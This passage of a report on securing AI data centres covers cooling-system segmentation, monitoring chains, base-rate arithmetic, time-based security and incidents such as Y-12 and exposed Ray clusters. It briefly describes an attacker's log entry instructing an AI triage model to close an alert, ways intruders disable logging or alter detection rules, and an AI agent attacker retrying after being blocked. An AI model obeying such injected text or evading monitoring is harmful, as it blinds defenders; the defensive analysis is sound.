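
Operators can also detect falsified sensor readings by checking whether they are physically plausible. When a large training job starts, the electrical load and the temperature of the returning water should both rise, so a temperature that stays perfectly steady may be more suspicious than one that varies. This check works best against crude falsification, because a well-informed attacker could imitate the expected changes.

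### Dividing the network

As with BMCs, the first job is to list the equipment, which is harder than it sounds. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that only seven of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices two years after the deadline. The zero-trust guide recommends building the list by passive monitoring, which means listening to existing traffic. Active scans send their own messages, and some old controllers crash when they receive unexpected ones.

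*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard NIST guide, recommends segmentation as a central measure, dividing the network so that a compromise in one part doesn't expose the rest. An operator can put the chillers, the electrical switchgear and the fire system in separate segments, with a buffer network between them and the offices. Vendors connect to a jump host in the buffer network, where the operator opens their access for one repair and closes it afterwards. An intruder who steals a chiller technician's password then shouldn't be able to reach the batteries.

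Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that many industrial devices can't be patched quickly without disrupting operations, so operators have to contain intruders by segmenting the network. John Gallagher of Viakoo, another security company, objects that such plans neglect repair, and says attackers regularly get in through default passwords and obsolete firmware. Both points apply to data centres, where segmentation protects an unpatched controller from attacks through the office network but not from a compromised device in its own segment.

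A one-way gateway is stricter than a firewall. It typically has a light transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other, so readings can leave but no command can return. A mistaken rule can't reverse the direction because the gateway has no hardware for sending data back. CISA recommends one-way transfer when OT data has to reach business networks. This suits cooling systems, where the main concern is someone taking control of the equipment. The readings are less sensitive, though they may still reveal when a company is training a model.

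Nobody can repair the plant remotely through a one-way gateway, and updates have to come in by another route, often on portable storage. Stuxnet may have entered Natanz this way. The site therefore needs a clean computer to check every file and device before it reaches the OT network.

NIST is revising the 2023 guide. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed fuller advice on particular kinds of OT, including building automation, and on technologies such as AI. NIST said it expected to publish a draft later in 2026. By early October 2026, it had apparently published nothing on power and cooling from the companion effort on data centres that Guo and Tomlinson mention. Until it does, operators have to adapt general OT guidance to buildings where cooling may have to recover within minutes.

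### Cut-outs and manual operation

A hardware cut-out stops a machine at a fixed physical limit without relying on a computer. In a simple thermal switch, a metal strip bends as it warms and breaks an electrical circuit. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high. Neither is connected to a network, so an intruder would have to be in the building to change its setting. Some modern circuit breakers, however, have electronic limits that an engineer can change over a network. These breakers protect against accidents but may not protect against an intruder who controls that network.

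Designers also have to decide what a safe stop is. Servers are safe when they are off, but a cooling pump that switches itself off to protect its motor may cause the servers to overheat. The pump's cut-out should therefore start a spare pump through a separate circuit, and a temperature switch at the rack should cut the servers' power if that fails. The switch protects expensive hardware but interrupts the training job, which then restarts from its last checkpoint. Staff need to test these devices regularly because a fault in a switch that has never operated may go unnoticed for years.

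Manual operation helps after the first few minutes. Many pumps and valves have a local switch that disconnects remote commands and lets a technician run the machine from its own panel. If a site has 40 pump units and each takes five minutes to inspect and start by hand, four technicians would need 50 minutes to start them all. That is too slow to prevent overheating, but it can restore service while specialists remove an intruder from the controllers. The technicians need practice and paper instructions, since the usual displays may be unavailable or show false readings.

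### AI in the control loop

Operators can use AI to predict breakdowns or adjust cooling to the load. The *Principles*, which CISA wrote with agencies from seven countries, don't object to this in general. They distinguish models that analyse sensor data, which operators typically use at levels 0 to 3, from large language models, which typically work on the business side with exported data. Language models can invent plausible but false information, and the *Principles* say that these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

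Their example of a reasonable use is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It can read OT data but can't send commands, and engineers treat its output as a recommendation. The example covers only the danger of replacing equipment too early. For a data centre, missing a fault is probably worse, because the generator may then fail during a power cut. Technicians should therefore still test the generator themselves.

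For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies want safety limits, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. The system should return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In a dense cluster, a person can't approve every adjustment if the coolant may overheat in two minutes. A sensible compromise is to let the AI choose targets within a narrow range, while ordinary controllers make the rapid adjustments and cut-outs enforce the outer limits.

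AI models can also become less accurate as the plant changes. A model trained to cool one generation of accelerators may miscalculate the cooling a hall needs after the operator installs racks that produce twice the heat. False alarms distract staff, and long reliance on automation may leave them unable to run the plant without it. The agencies recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, including temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

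Some OT products now come with AI features that need an internet connection, which can undo the operator's isolation of the OT network. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the product works without the vendor's cloud and to insist on being able to switch the AI off. They also prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the network.

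## Monitoring: from a recorded event to a response

Readings that leave a protected network help only if somebody acts on them. In a large data centre they usually go to the security operations centre, a team that searches records from the whole site for signs of intrusion. Guo and Tomlinson expect this team to have more work than the equivalent team at a scientific supercomputer, because an AI data centre has more varied users and exchanges more data with the outside.

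### Seven steps from sensor to containment

Suppose an intruder with a researcher's stolen password starts copying a model checkpoint. Seven steps have to work for monitoring to stop the copying.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The storage server notes which account opened which file | The server records changes to files but not reads |
| Log | The server sends the record to a separate store | The connection broke last month |
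| Detection rule | Software compares the record with a rule about copying whole checkpoints | An update changed the format of the records, so the rule no longer matches |
| Alert | The software sends a message to the analyst on duty | The message goes to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Triage | The analyst judges whether the alert deserves attention | 400 other alerts are ahead of it |
| Decision | Someone with authority decides to suspend the account | The only manager who may do so is asleep |
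| Containment | An administrator closes the account and its open sessions | The administrator changes the password but leaves the session open |

If any step fails, the earlier ones do not stop the theft, although the records may help investigators afterwards. An intruder must defeat every security layer but needs only one failure in this chain. If each of the seven steps works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Making one step perfect raises that only to 53%, so an operator who spends the whole budget on a better detector will probably gain little. Making every step work 99% of the time raises it to 93%.

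Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) suggests where monitoring fails in practice. The company analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks on working systems in the first half of 2026. The organisations tested logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%, so about three-quarters of the logged attacks produced no alert for an analyst to investigate. Picus sells this kind of testing, and some of the missing alerts may be harmless because a control had already blocked the attack. Still, the gap between logging and alerting is large enough that operators should probably check that step first.

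Sometimes there is no sensor. Mandiant (2026) found intruders settling in devices at the edge of the network, which typically lack standard monitoring. Google Cloud reports that one backdoor in such a device stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so a company that did so would have lost the record of how that intrusion began about ten months before discovering it.

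### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Signature detection looks for traces of known attacks, such as a particular malicious file, while anomaly detection looks for behaviour that is unusual for a given person or machine.

Dorothy Denning gave anomaly detection its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her hypothesis was that anyone who exploits a weakness will use the system abnormally, so its records should contain signs of the attack. Her model keeps a statistical profile of how each user or program normally behaves towards each file, program or device. The system compares new records with the profile, updates it, and reports anything too far from normal. One of her tests treats a measurement x as abnormal if

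|x − μ| > d × σ

Here μ is the average of past measurements, σ is their standard deviation (how widely they spread), and the operator chooses d. Suppose a researcher reads 50 gigabytes of checkpoints on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. With d = 4, the system reports any day above 90 gigabytes or below 10. If her daily totals follow a bell curve, it will wrongly report about one day in 16,000. Without that assumption, as Denning pointed out, the only guarantee is that no more than one measurement in 16 falls outside the limits. Research rarely follows a bell curve, and she may read 500 gigabytes for a good reason on the day she starts a new project.

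Anomaly detection can catch new attacks and insiders who misuse their own accounts. But Axelsson warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker may gradually train the system to treat theft as normal. An intruder who copies slightly more data each week raises the average with which the system compares new activity.

Signatures are quicker and more predictable, but they detect only what somebody has already described. In the Picus data reported in Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026), controls blocked one well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when the simulated attacker used it in the best-known way, and 3% of the time when the attacker used it differently for the same purpose.

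Most sites need both methods. Anomaly detection should work best where the range of normal activity is narrow. A person typing commands is suspicious in a weight enclave that runs only approved programs, but routine on a research network. Least privilege therefore improves monitoring as well as access control. Operators can also plant decoys, such as a file with a tempting name or a password that opens nothing. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so alerts from them are rarely false.

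### The base-rate problem

Suppose a data centre records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile, and its detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The detector will produce about 10 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, so an analyst will find a hostile event behind about one alert in 1,000.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

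P(I|A) is the probability that an event is an intrusion, given that the detector raised an alarm. P(I) is the base rate, or the share of all events that are hostile, and P(¬I) is the share that are harmless. P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|¬I) the false-alarm rate. With the figures above:

P(I|A) = 0.000001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

Even when a detector is 99% accurate, most of its alerts can be false if real incidents are rare. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Checking 10,000 alerts at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 104 analysts.

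A higher detection rate hardly helps, since a perfect detector would add one true alert every ten days. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 50% |

Even if 50% of alarms are real, operators may not trust them. Axelsson looked at studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, and concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He used these studies because nobody had done such experiments with intrusion alarms. In a 2026 survey by the security company ExtraHop, 30% of respondents said they had first missed an intrusion because of alert fatigue, according to ITPro's *Every hour ransomware goes undetected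 drastically increases its potential blast radius*.

A lack of alarms does not show that nothing hostile happened. If 10 of a day's 10 million events are hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9999% of events correctly and misses every hostile one. A supplier's claim of "accuracy" therefore means very little without the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because an intrusion usually leaves several traces and the defenders need to notice only one. If the 10 hostile events all belong to the same intrusion, a detector with an independent 50% chance of catching each event will catch at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Defenders can therefore often accept a much lower detection rate per event in exchange for fewer false alarms.

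### Combining signals

Software can also require two different signals before it alerts anyone. Suppose a second detector has the same rates as the first, and the system raises an alert only if both flag an event. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98% of hostile events and wrongly flags one harmless event in a million. False alerts fall from 10,000 to 10, and about half of all alerts are real.

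The two detectors' false alarms may again not be independent. A nightly backup, for example, reads many files and sends a lot of data, so it may trigger both a file detector and a network detector. If 1% of the events that falsely trigger one detector also trigger the other, the site gets 100 false alerts a day and only about 9% of its alerts are real. Combining signals from different sources should produce a smaller share of false alerts. Few innocent explanations cover a login from a new laptop, an account's first visit to the checkpoint store and an unusually large outgoing transfer all within one hour, even though each event has many when it occurs alone.

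Requiring detectors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If two detectors each catch 70% of attacks and work independently, both will flag only 49% of them. Waiting for more evidence also gives the intruder more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course. How long a defender can safely wait depends on how quickly the intruder can do harm.

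### Protection, detection and response time

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses a hijacking to show that even immediate detection is of little use without a timely response. In February 2014, the co-pilot of a flight from Addis Ababa to Rome hijacked the plane and told ground control that he was heading for Geneva. He landed there at 6:02 a.m. on a Monday. The Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

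Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, had turned this idea into a method. A site is secure against an attack if

P > D + R

P is the protection time, or how long the attacker needs to succeed. D is the time until the defenders detect the attack, and R is the time they then need to stop it. In a later article, Schwartau gives the example of a jeweller's shop. The window breaks at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off after a second and the police need two minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds with the jewels, which Schwartau calls the exposure time.

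He doubted that anyone could measure P for a computer network, and advised assuming that it is zero and asking how much damage an intruder could do in D + R. In his example, detection takes 10 seconds, telling someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a computer takes five and the repair takes two, for a total of nine minutes and 10 seconds. But he noted that notification sometimes takes 64 hours, which is how long an office is empty between five o'clock on Friday and nine on Monday.

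Monitoring that stops an intruder during the week can fail at the weekend if nobody is reading the alerts. Suppose an intruder in the office network of an AI company needs 20 hours to reach the weights and copy them. The monitoring system raises an alert after one hour, and during the week the staff need three more to shut the intruder out, so detection and response (D + R) take four hours. If the intruder gets in at 5 p.m. on Friday, the alert still arrives at 6 p.m., but nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday and the staff finish at noon. D + R is then 67 hours, and the intruder has copied the weights by 1 p.m. on Saturday.

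The company could build barriers that take more than three times as long to defeat, or it could pay someone to answer alerts at weekends. The second option is almost certainly cheaper, but the person on call needs permission to act. Schwartau had seen companies almost come to a halt during an attack because they had no policy on who could do what.

The method treats P, D and R as fixed numbers, but all of them vary. If the average attacker needs 20 hours and the average response takes four, a fast attacker may still beat a slow response. There is also very little evidence about P. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found exact detection times for 150, with an average of 198 days. Only five entries included an exact time between the break-in and the theft of data. In the four of those with an exact detection time, the theft came before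 detection. A database of disclosed breaches contains few attacks that defenders stopped in time, so these cases don't show that monitoring usually fails.

### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Intruders go unnoticed for a median of 14 days, according to the latest figure, and Mandiant attributes the 2025 increase largely to a group of long-lasting intrusions. ExtraHop's survey found that intruders went unnoticed for an average of two and a half weeks, and that nearly half of the organisations noticed them only after data had been stolen. A short time to detection doesn't always reflect well on the defenders, since 14% of them learned of the attack from the attackers, who typically wanted a ransom.

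Intruders can now reach a second machine or begin stealing data within minutes. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. The average among criminal groups fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025, according to *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026). The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (SecurityBrief, 2026) reports an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

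Many criminals also specialise, with one group breaking in and another using the access. According to Google Cloud, the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance. Google Cloud therefore advises defenders to treat alerts about routine malware as urgent. The advice makes sense, but it also increases the number of urgent alerts, which teams with a base-rate problem cannot handle.

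AI agents may make breakout time obsolete as a measure. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which security controls blocked an agent's first attempt. The agent switched to another method 29 seconds later, and within another 17 minutes it had obtained five password hashes from the server that controls logins. CrowdStrike traced four such attackers between May and August 2026. It could observe them because they had left their own tools exposed on the internet, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

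Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) finds that the excitement about AI has not substantially changed practical defence, and Google Cloud still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and organisational failures. Both findings are compatible with CrowdStrike's figures, since the weaknesses may be old even if attackers now exploit them faster. Because of that speed, a person can't approve every containment step in an AI data centre, and some steps, such as suspending a suspicious session, have to happen automatically.

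### The break-in at Y-12

The United States processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons at Y-12, in Tennessee. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium, according to *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012). They defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer.

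The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) shows that the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. The sensors had worked, but nearly everything after that went wrong.

A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. Its picture showed the intruders, but he missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up at night unannounced. The first officer to reach the scene took a phone call in his car and did not notice the intruders until they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and a supervisor had to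 do that.

The inspector general traced these failures to decisions made long before. Managers had classed the cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. When a device failed, they sent a guard to check each time it raised an alarm, and this substitute tended to become permanent. A senior official thought these substitutes, along with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. One company maintained the equipment while another employed the guards. Contractor and government officials both received a daily list of broken devices, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures.

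The testers had missed the problem because they checked only whether each device delivered a signal. Another security feature had stopped working, and nobody knew when. If it had been working, the guards would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone. An assessment two months earlier had rated the probability of detection as high, but it covered only the alarm system.

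A data centre should check that suspicious log entries reach a person who responds, not just that every server is sending logs. It can test this better by staging a harmless attack without warning the staff and timing the response. The plan has to stay secret, or staff can prepare for it. During an inspection at Y-12 a month after a break-in there, an inspector found a copy of the guards' upcoming knowledge test in a patrol vehicle, the DOE Office of Inspector General later reported.

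The inquiry was quick and preliminary, and the intruders never got into the building. The case is still useful because the site had money, trained guards and working sensors, so a lack of resources alone can't easily explain the failure.

### What AI data centres make harder

The traffic inside a training cluster is too heavy to record in full. If 10,000 accelerators each send 400 gigabits a second, they produce about 43 exabytes a day, which is comparable to the capacity of the largest storage systems. The operator can instead record summaries of which machines communicated, when and how much. If each accelerator has 100 connections and the network sends a 100-byte summary of each connection every minute, the summaries total 144 gigabytes a day. They omit the contents of the traffic, but training traffic is regular, so an accelerator that contacts a machine outside its own job should stand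 out.

Much of this traffic also bypasses the monitoring software on the servers. To save time, training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system in each transfer. Security software that watches the operating system therefore cannot record the individual transfers. However, the operating system does help set up each connection, and the network cards and switches count the traffic that passes through them. An operator can compare these connection records and traffic counts with the scheduler's list of which machines should be working together. A compromised network card could report false counts, so the operator should check them against the switch's counts.

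The final difficulty is deciding what to do about an alert. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates containment. A simple rule is to halt a job if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the alert is real, L is the loss that halting would prevent, and C is the cost of halting. Suppose 10,000 accelerators cost $3 an hour each and an investigation takes six hours. C is then $180,000. If one alert in 1,000 is real, halting makes sense only if it prevents a loss of more than $180 million. If half of them are real, $360,000 is enough. Reducing false alarms therefore makes managers more willing to act, as well as saving analysts' time.

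To stop a suspected theft, operators can close the routes out of the cluster while training continues, because accelerators don't need an outside connection to finish a calculation. Suspected sabotage is harder to handle, since every further hour of training may be wasted. Operators can pause at the next checkpoint, examine a few machines and, if necessary, return to a checkpoint from before the first suspicious event, provided they have kept one that old.

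### AI-assisted triage

A language model can read an alert, collect related records and suggest whether a person should look at it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, uses this method to separate real signals from daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating these signals revealed an intrusion in July 2026. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

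The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Its advice to have such a model ready before an incident seems sound for any data centre. An AI company could use its own model, as long as an intruder in the cluster can't reach the defenders' copy.

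Hugging Face doesn't report how many real alerts its system dismissed, which is the most important number. Suppose an AI model filters the alerts from the detector with 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, removing 99% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones. Analysts would then have about 110 alerts a day to read, which two people could manage, but the model would discard a real alert every two days on average. Analysts who rechecked a random 1% of the discarded alerts would do about 99 checks a day and find a real alert only about once every 200 days. They could measure how often the model dismisses real attacks much sooner by planting test attacks and counting how many it dismisses.

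Unlike an ordinary filter, a language model may follow instructions that attackers write into a log, such as a file name that tells it to close the alert. The model should therefore be allowed to rank and explain alerts but not to delete them or change the detection rules. Some alerts, such as those from a decoy or from the system that signs programs for the enclave, should always go to a person. Analysts may also stop questioning a model that is usually right, particularly when it explains a wrong answer fluently.

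Used this way, AI triage is probably worthwhile, because without it staff at many sites never get through the alert queue. But it speeds up only some of the steps between a recorded event and a response. The July intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

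### Watching staff and customers

Anomaly detection requires a profile of each person's habits, such as when they work, where they log in and what they read, so the base-rate problem affects people as well as events. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is stealing data, and a detector that catches 99% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. It will probably flag the thief along with about 20 innocent colleagues, so a manager who treats each alert as proof will be wrong about 20 times out of 21.

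Constant observation may also drive people to use private phones and laptops, which the company cannot monitor. The best compromise is to record access to valuable assets in detail and everything else lightly. A company needs to know who opened a checkpoint but rarely needs the text of private messages. Analysts can see code numbers instead of names until an alert justifies identifying the person, with a second employee's approval. Staff are more likely to accept monitoring if the company promises not to use the records to judge their work and keeps that promise.

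Customers have a similar interest, because the gateway's logs may contain medical questions, business plans or passwords pasted in by mistake. Keeping logs for a long time helps investigators trace slow intrusions, but it also gives a thief more to steal. Operators can keep connection records, which show who connected and when, for years and delete the content much sooner.

### Protecting the monitoring system

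Axelsson expected attacks on intrusion detectors to increase as more sites installed them. An intruder can try to stop the logging, flood analysts with false alarms, or change a detection rule so that it no longer matches the intruder's activity. Picus Security found that controls blocked only 1% of simulated attempts to stop a machine from recording its command history. Keeping logs in a separate store with its own administrators, and raising an alarm when a server stops sending them, should limit what an intruder gains by disabling logging.

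Detection rules need the same protection as the records. Analysts constantly add exceptions to reduce false alarms, and one broad exception, such as ignoring everything a backup account does, may hide an intruder for months. A second person should approve each exception, and it should expire unless someone renews it. The rules are also worth keeping secret, because an intruder who can read them knows which limits to stay under.

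A monitoring product that can command every server is as dangerous as any other supervisory system, so sensors near the weights should only send data, ideally through a one-way gateway. Analysts then can't use the monitoring system to isolate a server, so they need a separate tool with a few fixed commands and its own accounts.

The operator should also test the complete chain every day, ideally at random times. A script can open a decoy file and record how long it takes before someone answers the alert. If nobody does, a step in the chain is broken. The measured times give D and much of R in Schwartau's formula.

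## How controls become weak, and the intrusions that followed

A daily test can show that a control has stopped working, but not why. In several well-known incidents at AI companies, staff had left a service open, issued a credential that was too powerful or dismissed a warning. The weakness stayed in place until an outsider came across it, and nobody had to defeat a strong control first.

### Services without a password

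In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek rose to first place in Apple's App Store and set off a sell-off in technology shares, as Nolan reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (2025). Researchers at the security company Wiz then examined the systems DeepSeek had connected to the internet and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password.

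The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor had full control of it and might have been able to go further into the company's network. Wiz only listed its contents and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else had found it first.

Companies often guard logs less carefully than the systems that produce them, because they see logs as a by-product. These logs contained working keys, so they needed the same protection as the systems those keys opened.

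Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many machines, had a similar weakness by design. It runs whatever code a user submits, and for years it had no login. In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and its developer, Anyscale, soon fixed four. The fifth was the missing login (CVE-2023-48022), which Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

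Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run other people's code, so anyone who can reach a cluster can run code on it, and protection has to come from the network around the cluster. The company also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect to secure that network. It conceded that a login could be useful as one layer among several, and promised to add one.

The fear was reasonable, but many users neglected network security even without a login to rely on. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a study from the company Oligo Security, reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo published its first study in March 2024. Some of these are traps set by other researchers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure measures exposure, not intrusions. Criminals used the captured clusters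 mainly to mine cryptocurrency, on accelerators that rent for $3 to $4 an hour, and rival groups forced each other off the same machines.

On some clusters, Ray's display showed the accelerators as idle while the mining software was using them. An operator could have caught this by comparing the display with each rack's power meter, which an intruder in Ray can't control. Removing the criminals' tools from the web achieved little, since the open servers were still there. GitLab, a site for storing code, closed their account on 5 November 2025, and within five days they were working from GitHub, a competitor.

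Ray has had a login since version 2.52.0, but NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* describes it as optional. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated the decision to leave it off by default 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and noted that Ray's makers plan to turn it on by default. The body that manages vulnerability records later withdrew VulnCheck's entry because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it conflicted with the older record and did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model.

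The dispute matters because most companies find weaknesses by checking their software versions against a list of known flaws. Updating Ray doesn't remove this one by itself, so somebody has to check how each cluster is set up. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would have spared operators that work, whereas an optional login mostly protects people who already know about the danger.

### A link that opened too much

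Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from the company's cloud storage. The link contained a credential, a shared access signature, that let anyone with the link get in without an account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* revealed in 2023 that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The Record reports that these data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The credential was valid until 2051 and, according to BeyondMachines, gave full control of the account, so a stranger could have changed the files as well as read them.

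Ordinary limits on the link would have reduced the damage. A link to the models alone would have kept the backups private, and a read-only link would have prevented tampering. OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023) dates the exposure to 2020, so a link that expired after a month would have stopped working years before Wiz found it.

Tampering was probably the greater danger. ThreatDown's *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed terabytes of sensitive data* repeats Wiz's warning that an attacker could have put malicious code into every model in the account and infected the users who trusted Microsoft's page. Microsoft revoked the link two days after Wiz reported it.

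One reason nobody at Microsoft cancelled the link sooner is that such links are hard to track. Wiz, quoted in Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023), pointed out that Microsoft's cloud offered no central place to manage them. An operator can't review a credential that isn't listed anywhere. For an AI data centre, the safest rule is probably to forbid credentials of this kind for any storage that also holds checkpoints, and to publish models from a separate account that contains nothing else.

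### Exceptions with no end date

According to Microsoft (2023), its scan of public code had detected the link before Wiz did, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft has since fixed the cause of the error and extended the scan to any such link that grants excessive privileges or stays valid for too long.

A false-positive label is a kind of exception. It makes the software ignore a finding from then on, and usually nobody looks at it again. If every dismissal expired after six months, a different person could review the finding, preferably without reading the first reviewer's note.

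Temporary access becomes permanent in much the same way. An engineer needs to repair a storage system on a Friday night, and a colleague grants her administrator's rights because working out the exact permissions would take hours. The rights tend to stay after the repair, because removing them might break a program that has come to depend on them. If the rights have an expiry date, they lapse unless somebody asks to keep them. The operator can also record which permissions an account uses over three months and withdraw the rest, though this may remove rights needed only in an emergency.

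### Software from outside

AI developers build on packages, models and datasets published by strangers, and each one runs with the privileges of the program that loads it. The malicious torchtriton package exploited this in 2022, as did a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the repository contained malware that disabled security tools and put passwords stored in the victim's browser at risk. It advised victims to rebuild infected machines from clean copies, because changing the passwords alone is not enough, and to check other downloaded models against the official accounts of OpenAI and other suppliers.

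In the PyTorch and Hugging Face cases, the malware looked familiar. The usual defence is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved package and refuse any file that doesn't match. A second measure is to open new software first in an isolated environment that holds no credentials, so that any malware has little to steal.

Fixed versions also delay security patches, and attackers now exploit published flaws quickly. An operator could hold routine updates for a week, which gives others time to notice a malicious one, and let urgent patches through after a short review. But the operator would have to tell the two apart, and an attacker may well label a malicious update as urgent.

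Fingerprints also don't help if the file was already malicious when the company approved it, or if the supplier's own systems were open to tampering at the time. Microsoft's careless handling of a credential could have let an attacker tamper with a model in its storage account, and any company that then recorded that model's fingerprint would have been checking for the wrong file.

### Why competent companies accept weak controls

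Microsoft had a working scanner and people who knew how to use it. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for many weak controls, and economists and sociologists offer better ones.

The British researcher Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 study) argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could prevent a loss are not the ones who suffer it. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

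The same reasoning applies to a company that considers a new control. It will gain from the control if

C < p × L

where C is the yearly cost, p is the amount by which the control lowers the yearly chance of a breach, and L is what a breach would cost the company. Suppose the control costs $200,000 and lowers the chance by two percentage points, and a breach would cost the company $5 million and its customers $20 million. The company saves $100,000 a year on average and should refuse. If it had to bear the customers' losses too, the saving would be $500,000 and it should buy.

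DeepSeek exposed its users' chats, and criminals took computing time from Ray's users, not from its makers. A company with weak controls can also face consequences itself. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that after the July 2026 intrusion, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding details and Alabama's issued a subpoena. Such consequences are uncertain and arrive late, so managers probably give them less weight than the price of the control when budgeting.

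Another difficulty is that nothing visible happens when security works. Suppose a company without a particular control has a 2% chance of a breach each year, and a company with it has a 0.2% chance. Over ten years, the first has an 82% chance of no breach and the second a 98% chance. A manager can therefore learn very little from ten years without a breach about whether the control is working, but she sees its cost, and the complaints about it, every month.

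The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a subtler process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers examined the damage and judged it acceptable, and because those flights returned safely, later damage looked normal. She found that people had mostly followed their organisation's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, so stricter punishment for breaking rules would probably not have helped.

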